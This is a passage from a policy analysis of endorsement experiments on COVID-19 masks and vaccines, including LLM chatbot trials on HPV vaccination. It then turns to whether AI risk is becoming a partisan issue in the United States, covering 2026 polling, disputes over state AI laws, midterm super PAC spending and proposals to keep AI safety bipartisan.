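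By the spring of 2021 no endorser helped. Among 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated, an endorsement from Biden lowered willingness to get the vaccine by about 10 points and one from Barack Obama by 11, and Democrats did not respond clearly better than Republicans. Fauci's effect had become slightly negative, though this could have been due to chance. The people most open to persuasion had already been vaccinated, so the decline may reflect who was left more than any loss of standing by Fauci.

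Plain information was safer than endorsements. In autumn 2022, a message that warned of a winter surge and reminded people that boosters protect against severe disease raised vaccinated people's willingness to get a booster by more than 8 points, with similar increases in both parties. Some other factual messages had no effect. *Endorsements vs. information* also relied on stated intentions, and its analyses were not preregistered.

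Results from other trials differ on whether facts or partisans persuade better. *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* (Golos, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) found that in May 2020, scientific messages raised the odds of intending to be vaccinated by 32% compared with partisan ones. (If 60% of people shown partisan messages intended to be vaccinated, about 66% of those shown scientific messages would.) In October the benefit appeared only among Democrats. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* tested messages on unvaccinated people in April 2021 and found no clear advantage in matching the message to the audience, and only weak evidence that Trump persuaded conservatives.

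Endorsements can backfire outside the United States too. *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent* reports a March 2025 survey of 3,124 people in Kazakhstan that randomly varied which messenger recommended vaccinating children. Endorsements from authorities made parents less inclined to do it.

Trump's endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines did not persuade all of his supporters. When he told a rally in Alabama in August 2021 to "take the vaccines", some of the crowd booed, and he replied that they had their freedoms, according to The Hill's *Supporters at Alabama rally boo Trump* (2021). AP's *Trump reveals he got COVID-19 booster shot to a booing crowd* reports that a Dallas audience booed that December when he said he had received a booster, and that he told them to take credit for the vaccines and drew cheers by opposing mandates.

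People who attend rallies are unusually committed, so the boos do not show how most Republicans felt, but a reaction like that might lead a politician to stop recommending a vaccine he believes in. Trump had been vaccinated in private, and Larsen and colleagues had to build their advertisement from old clips because he had done little to publicise his support.

### Why null results are hard to interpret

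Several early experiments found little or no effect from endorsements. *Partisan Endorsement Experiments Do Not Affect Mass Opinion on COVID-19* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2020) surveyed a national sample of Americans on 21–23 March 2020 and found that neither partisan endorsements nor messages from Trump had a significant effect on health behaviour or policy opinions. A survey of 1,912 Pennsylvanians in April found that support for distancing was already strong, and that attributing the advice to officials or experts did not change support much.

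In *Elite Endorsement Experiments about COVID-19*, Pepinsky (2022) looked back at these and other null results, including three from his own projects. He admits that they have hardly changed his belief that leaders strongly influenced the public, and he thinks the experiments were too weak to show that influence. This is a serious criticism of the method, because if null results from such experiments are weak evidence about leaders' influence, positive results should not count for much either.

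One plausible reason for the null results is that respondents already knew where the politicians stood. Such experiments measure the effect of one more sentence in a questionnaire, which adds little to the party cues that mattered most, repeated by many people over months of speeches and television. Konechni's study avoids part of this problem, since Trump's endorsement of masks was real and surprising.

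### Conversations with AI systems

An AI chatbot belongs to no party and can respond to each person's worry, so it might avoid the rejection that politicians face. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, or who were unsure whether their children had been. Some parents talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for hesitating and tried to persuade them. Other parents read official leaflets or nothing.

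Parents who used the standard chatbot rated themselves more likely to vaccinate than parents who read nothing, by about half a standard deviation. But "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the study's senior researcher, said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026). The leaflets did slightly better than the standard chatbot, and a chattier version of the chatbot did worse. After 45 days, the leaflets still had a modest effect and the chatbots had none. None of the three raised the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

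A longer trial in China had better results. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* followed 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in 2024, about half of whom could use a chatbot for two weeks. In that time, 7.1% of the parents with the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the other parents. The other parents received only usual care, so the trial does not show that a chatbot works better than a good leaflet.

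We can't learn much about partisan disputes from either trial. Sehgal and colleagues chose HPV partly because it is less politicised than COVID-19. Current models are also far more capable than GPT-4o, so a newer chatbot might persuade more people, but only if they were willing to talk to it.

### How much of the gap a message could close

The table compares three effects with the partisan gap at about the same time. The row for Pink and colleagues is only a rough guide, because it treats their result as points on a 100-point scale and their measure of intentions differs from the one used for the 34-point gap.

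| Message | Effect on Republicans | Partisan gap | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses masks, July 2020 (Konechni) | 5 points more wearing masks | About 12 points | 40% |
| Republican leaders endorse vaccines, 2021 (Pink and colleagues) | 5.7 points higher intentions | 34 points among the unvaccinated | About 17% |
| Trump advertisement, October 2021 (Larsen and colleagues) | About 0.9 points more vaccinated | 29 points | About 3% |

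The last row is based on an estimated rise of 0.57 percentage points in the share of all residents vaccinated, and on the assumption that Republicans made up two-thirds of residents and took every extra dose. An advertisement can therefore be excellent value for money while closing very little of the gap.

The 40% in the first row depends on how the survey measured mask-wearing. Axios' *The president's pandemic cues* (2020) reported that the partisan gap in wearing a mask at all times outside the home grew from 14 points in April to 41 in July. Five points would be about an eighth of the July gap.

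Messages that persuade both parties equally do not close the gap between them. If a warning raises willingness from 80% to 88% among Democrats and from 45% to 53% among Republicans, the difference is still 35 points. The warning may save many lives anyway, and a health agency should usually prefer it to an endorsement that narrows the gap by making Democrats less willing.

### Before or after an issue divides

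The largest shift in behaviour followed Trump's endorsement of masks in July 2020, when the dispute was a few months old. Fauci could still persuade people in both parties that October. By the following spring, endorsements of the vaccine mostly failed or backfired among people who had not taken it, and by the end of the year Trump's supporters were booing him. This suggests that trusted messengers do more good before people have committed themselves. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* makes the same argument to explain why its results were weaker than those of trials from the summer of 2020.

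The evidence that the timing of an endorsement matters is suggestive at best. The studies used different messages and measured different outcomes, and the people still unvaccinated were more reluctant each month. Robertson and colleagues found Trump persuasive in March 2021, weeks before other researchers found him unpersuasive. A proper test would follow the same people from the start of a dispute and give randomly chosen groups the same endorsement at different times.

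An early endorsement can backfire if only one side's leader makes it. Trump's support for a vaccine in October 2020, before one was available, made Democrats less willing to take it. His pairing with Fauci suggests that a joint endorsement is safer, and leaders can agree to one more easily before their supporters have taken sides.

Early endorsements may look useless when researchers test them, because people who already agree have little room to change. Their main value would be to stop a party from later adopting the opposite position. No trial has measured that, because researchers would have to persuade real leaders to keep to a shared message for months.

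## Whether AI risk is becoming a party issue

In late 2026, most Democrats and most Republicans wanted stricter rules on AI, but Democrats were more likely to think it was developing too fast. A few years earlier, Republicans had been the more worried party. Trials during the pandemic suggest that trusted messengers do the most good before people take sides. If so, there may not be much time left to use them on AI.

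### What the polls show

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points. The margin of error was 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans (AP-NORC, 2026). This gives the gap a margin of about 6.4 points (√(4.3² + 4.7²)), so the true gap is probably between 16 and 28 points.

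The table compares that gap with others from 2026. The first four rows come from a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safeguards, as reported in Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026). The fifth comes from *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. The sixth uses rounded figures from Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026).

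| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release should be mandatory | June | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Developers should not build AI until they can control it | June | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI should have a guaranteed off switch | June | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Congress should address loss of control | June | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| AI needs more regulation | October | 74% | 61% | 13 |
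| The US should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 76% | 54% | 22 |

Groups that favour regulation paid for some of these polls, but other surveys had similar results. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which covers 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts, found that large majorities of both parties favoured a federal agency to monitor AI.

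The parties' agreement on AI rules that nobody has yet had to live under is weak evidence that they would keep agreeing. Americans give up nothing by telling a pollster they support an off switch for AI. The parties also largely agreed on closing schools in March 2020, but within a year they disagreed sharply.

The parties differ more when a question involves a trade-off. About eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a high priority, with little difference between the parties. But Republicans care more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats care more about the environment, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they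 were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

### How the parties changed places

Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. For several years Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say they were mainly concerned, but by June 2025 the parties were nearly even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*). The overall share who were mainly concerned stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026 (Park 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*), so concern probably rose among Democrats by about as much as it fell among Republicans.

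The clearest evidence of a change comes from two questions that Pew asked in both 2024 and 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 54% in 2024. Among Republicans the share fell from 70% to 61%, so Democrats replaced them as the more doubtful party.

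The change of president explains much of this, as it did with trust in the CDC. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). The question was worded differently from the one in 2024, but Republicans seem to have become the more trusting party almost at once. Democrats' trust in the CDC's recommendations, by contrast, was still high that month and collapsed only after the agency's conduct changed. Most people know far less about the government's work on AI than about the CDC's work, so they may judge it more by who is in charge.

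Views of AI companies also changed. In 2024, Democrats and Republicans were about equally doubtful that American companies would develop AI responsibly (59% and 60%). By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were doubtful. Several of the companies' leaders had become publicly friendly with Trump by then, and some had attended his inauguration. Democrats may have lowered their opinion of the companies for that reason or because of what the companies were doing, but the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

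Voters have not settled on which party handles AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll that month, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Two weeks later, registered voters preferred the Democrats by 42% to 29% in *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In that poll, 29% of voters named neither party on AI, compared with 9% to 22% on the other six issues.

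Age divides Americans over AI about as much as party does. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. This age divide may help prevent a party split. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, warn that conflict tends to escalate when opinions line up neatly with group membership. When opinions cut across groups, each side has members who can vouch for the other's concerns.

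### What politicians have done

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted against the bill if she had. Seventeen Republican governors also objected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to remove the ban. Senators were less united than that vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the ban, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost.

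Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected that a president cannot override state laws by executive order. The administration had not settled on an alternative. The Next Web described months of internal deliberation and another order that the White House scrapped.

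This dispute is partly between Washington and the states, so Republican governors who want to regulate AI have a reason to resist a Republican president. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, signed a narrower AI law that June. By contrast, when Trump encouraged protests against state COVID-19 restrictions in 2020, he mostly targeted Democratic governors.

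In 2026 the heads of some leading AI companies called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, and Trump opposed it because he feared China would gain an advantage. His opposition is the closest thing so far to a party cue on the pace of AI. Not all Republicans have followed it, since 54% still think AI is developing too fast, though someone can think so and still oppose a slowdown. Among all adults, 67% disapprove of how Trump is handling AI. Most voters also think neither his administration nor Congress takes the risks seriously enough, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

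Some politicians and public figures have worked across party lines. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The next month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

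Signing a statement is easy, and none of these three held office. Still, joint endorsements avoided a partisan backlash in the vaccine experiments, and the timing of this one was good because Bannon and Rice signed before most voters had linked the issue to a party.

### Money and the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-known, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates of both parties and wants a single national policy instead of differing state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First. Two former members of Congress, one from each party,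 founded it to support candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The industry's side lost most of the races in which it spent heavily. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together. By the morning after the election, twelve of the competitive races in which these super PACs had spent money had a result, and their side had lost nine. Across those twelve races, they spent $74.7 million (73%) on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that their record looked better in safe seats, where the candidates they backed were always going to win.

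Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans the AI groups backed were defeated. Public First, which opposed the industry in the campaign, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But the results fit a simpler explanation, which is that voters favored Democrats that year. Five weeks before the election, Quinnipiac found voters preferring a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, and in a year like that many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements.

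Anger over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI needs, helped shape several important races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Voters can object to a data centre's noise or its effect on electricity bills without worrying about misaligned AI. Democrats won control of Congress, and politicians who think the issue helped them have a reason to campaign on it again. Republicans might then defend the industry, or decide that defending it loses votes.

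*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes industry super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. In the Quinnipiac poll, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Yet Navigator found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy, so a politician can oppose regulation without losing many votes over it.

### Outside the United States

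Americans are more worried about AI than people in many other countries. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of the United States and 24 other countries. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of people in South Korea.

Low concern about AI doesn't mean that parties agree on it, but parties in the EU and Britain have cooperated on AI policy. The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with support from the main centre-left and centre-right groups. In Britain, a Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the next Labour government kept it but renamed it and put more emphasis on security. Neither decision imposed much on ordinary voters. Canada's parties also agreed at the start of the pandemic, but their supporters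 divided after restrictions and mandates had been in place for a while.

### How readily opinion could divide

Polls measure current opinion, but not how far it would shift if party leaders took opposite sides on AI. Researchers could test this by adapting Flores and colleagues' experiment on lockdowns. They could describe the same AI rule, such as a licence for training the most powerful systems, to all participants and randomly attribute it to Trump, leading Democrats, both or independent experts. They would need about 1,500 Republicans in each group to reliably detect a 5-point effect on Republicans' support.

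The rule in the experiment should have a realistic downside, such as higher prices or a risk of falling behind China. Otherwise the experiment would have the same weakness as the polls. Researchers should also run it early and again after a public fight, since party cues may have a much larger effect by then.

If Trump endorsed strict AI safeguards, he might win over many Republicans but make some Democrats suspicious of a policy they now support, as happened when he endorsed a vaccine in 2020.

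### Proposals to keep AI safety out of party conflict

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy changes slowly when specialists settle an issue quietly and can change abruptly when parties fight over it in public. Gun control went from the first kind of issue to the second. Many politicians treated it mainly as crime prevention until 1977, when National Rifle Association members replaced leaders who wanted to focus on hunting and marksmanship. States have since passed sharply opposed laws, although most people in both parties still want to keep guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders. A party fight over AI might likewise leave a few basic safeguards in place, but these would be enough only if the risk from AI is fairly easy to control.

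Some AI safety writers recommend steps to keep specialists and both parties talking:

- give members of Congress from both parties regular joint briefings;
- publish results from standard tests of dangerous capabilities, so that politicians argue from the same facts;
- set up a confidential database where AI companies report accidents, modelled on the one that American pilots use;
- bring experts and ordinary citizens together to discuss rules before the parties adopt positions;
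- describe the danger in terms that appeal to everyone, and give early access to reports to journalists of different political leanings.

Evidence from the pandemic best supports the joint briefings, because leaders' positions strongly shaped their supporters' opinions. Shared facts helped less than their advocates might expect, since the partisan gap in concern grew even though Americans could read daily counts of COVID-19 deaths. A confidential database could encourage companies to be honest, but it could backfire if someone leaked it. When scientists' private doubts about the origin of the virus became public, many Republicans took them as proof of a cover-up.

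AI safety advocates also disagree about how closely to align with AI ethics researchers, who study present harms such as discrimination. Many Americans associate that field with the left. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and some ethics researchers criticised it for focusing on speculative dangers. Bristow and colleagues think the two camps have more in common than they appear to, since both distrust companies' promises and support many of the same rules. Some advocates would rather stay neutral and cooperate on particular laws without joining a single movement.

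### Whether to avoid other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, makes the stricter recommendation that AI safety organisations take no position on any other issue, that their public representatives keep quiet about unrelated causes, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties. The essay gives the example of an astronomer who says that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and who spends her spare time posting about housing policy. People would start to doubt that she believed her own warning, and those who disagreed with her about housing would have a reason to ignore her. The essay accepts that AI safety needs politics, including treaties and limits on computing power. In the discussion below it, its author names Hawley, Blackburn, Greene and DeSantis as Republicans who already worry about AI.

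The essay's main precedent is climate change, which divided the parties even though campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet. The essay attributes this division to fossil fuel companies, which spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing cause, and to activists who made that easier by speaking out on many other subjects.

Other writers on AI safety draw a similar lesson from the history of American environmentalism, which had support in both parties in the 1980s. Campaigners allied themselves closely with Democrats such as Al Gore and did too little to find Republican partners. They also backed measures that were likely to lose. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, with exemptions for favoured industries. Congress rejected it, and Republicans campaigned against it before winning the House in 1994. In 1997 the Senate voted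 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries, and Clinton's government agreed to the Kyoto Protocol anyway. On this view, environmentalists could have kept more Republican support by designing better bills and finding allies in both parties.

Campaigners may be unable to stop AI risk from dividing the parties, but leaders and activists can affect how wide the split becomes. The issue is important, and regulating AI threatens large profits. Companies can pay to make regulation look partisan, as fossil fuel companies did. COVID-19 also suggests that a split may be hard to prevent, because Republican and Democratic governments had both planned for pandemics and the parties still divided within weeks. But most other rich countries divided less than the United States over both COVID-19 and climate change.

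Neither the essay nor the history of environmentalism shows how much support a movement loses by taking up other causes. The closest case in the pandemic is health professionals' open letter supporting the George Floyd protests, but the complaints about it do not show how many people it turned against health officials.

One reader of the essay thought AI safety advocates should have joined the left long ago. He argued that this would have made them warier of commercial motives, and that fewer would have gone to work for the companies now racing to build more powerful systems. The essay's author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, which is nearly the opposite of thinking it could end the world. Another reader expected a split between nationalists and internationalists rather than between left and right. The Fox News poll gives this some support, since the parties agreed far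 more on the need for regulation than on whether to coordinate it with other countries.

The 2026 results make an alliance with one party less useful, at least for passing federal laws. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal law in those two years would need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Advocates who work only with Democrats could still get laws passed in states such as California.
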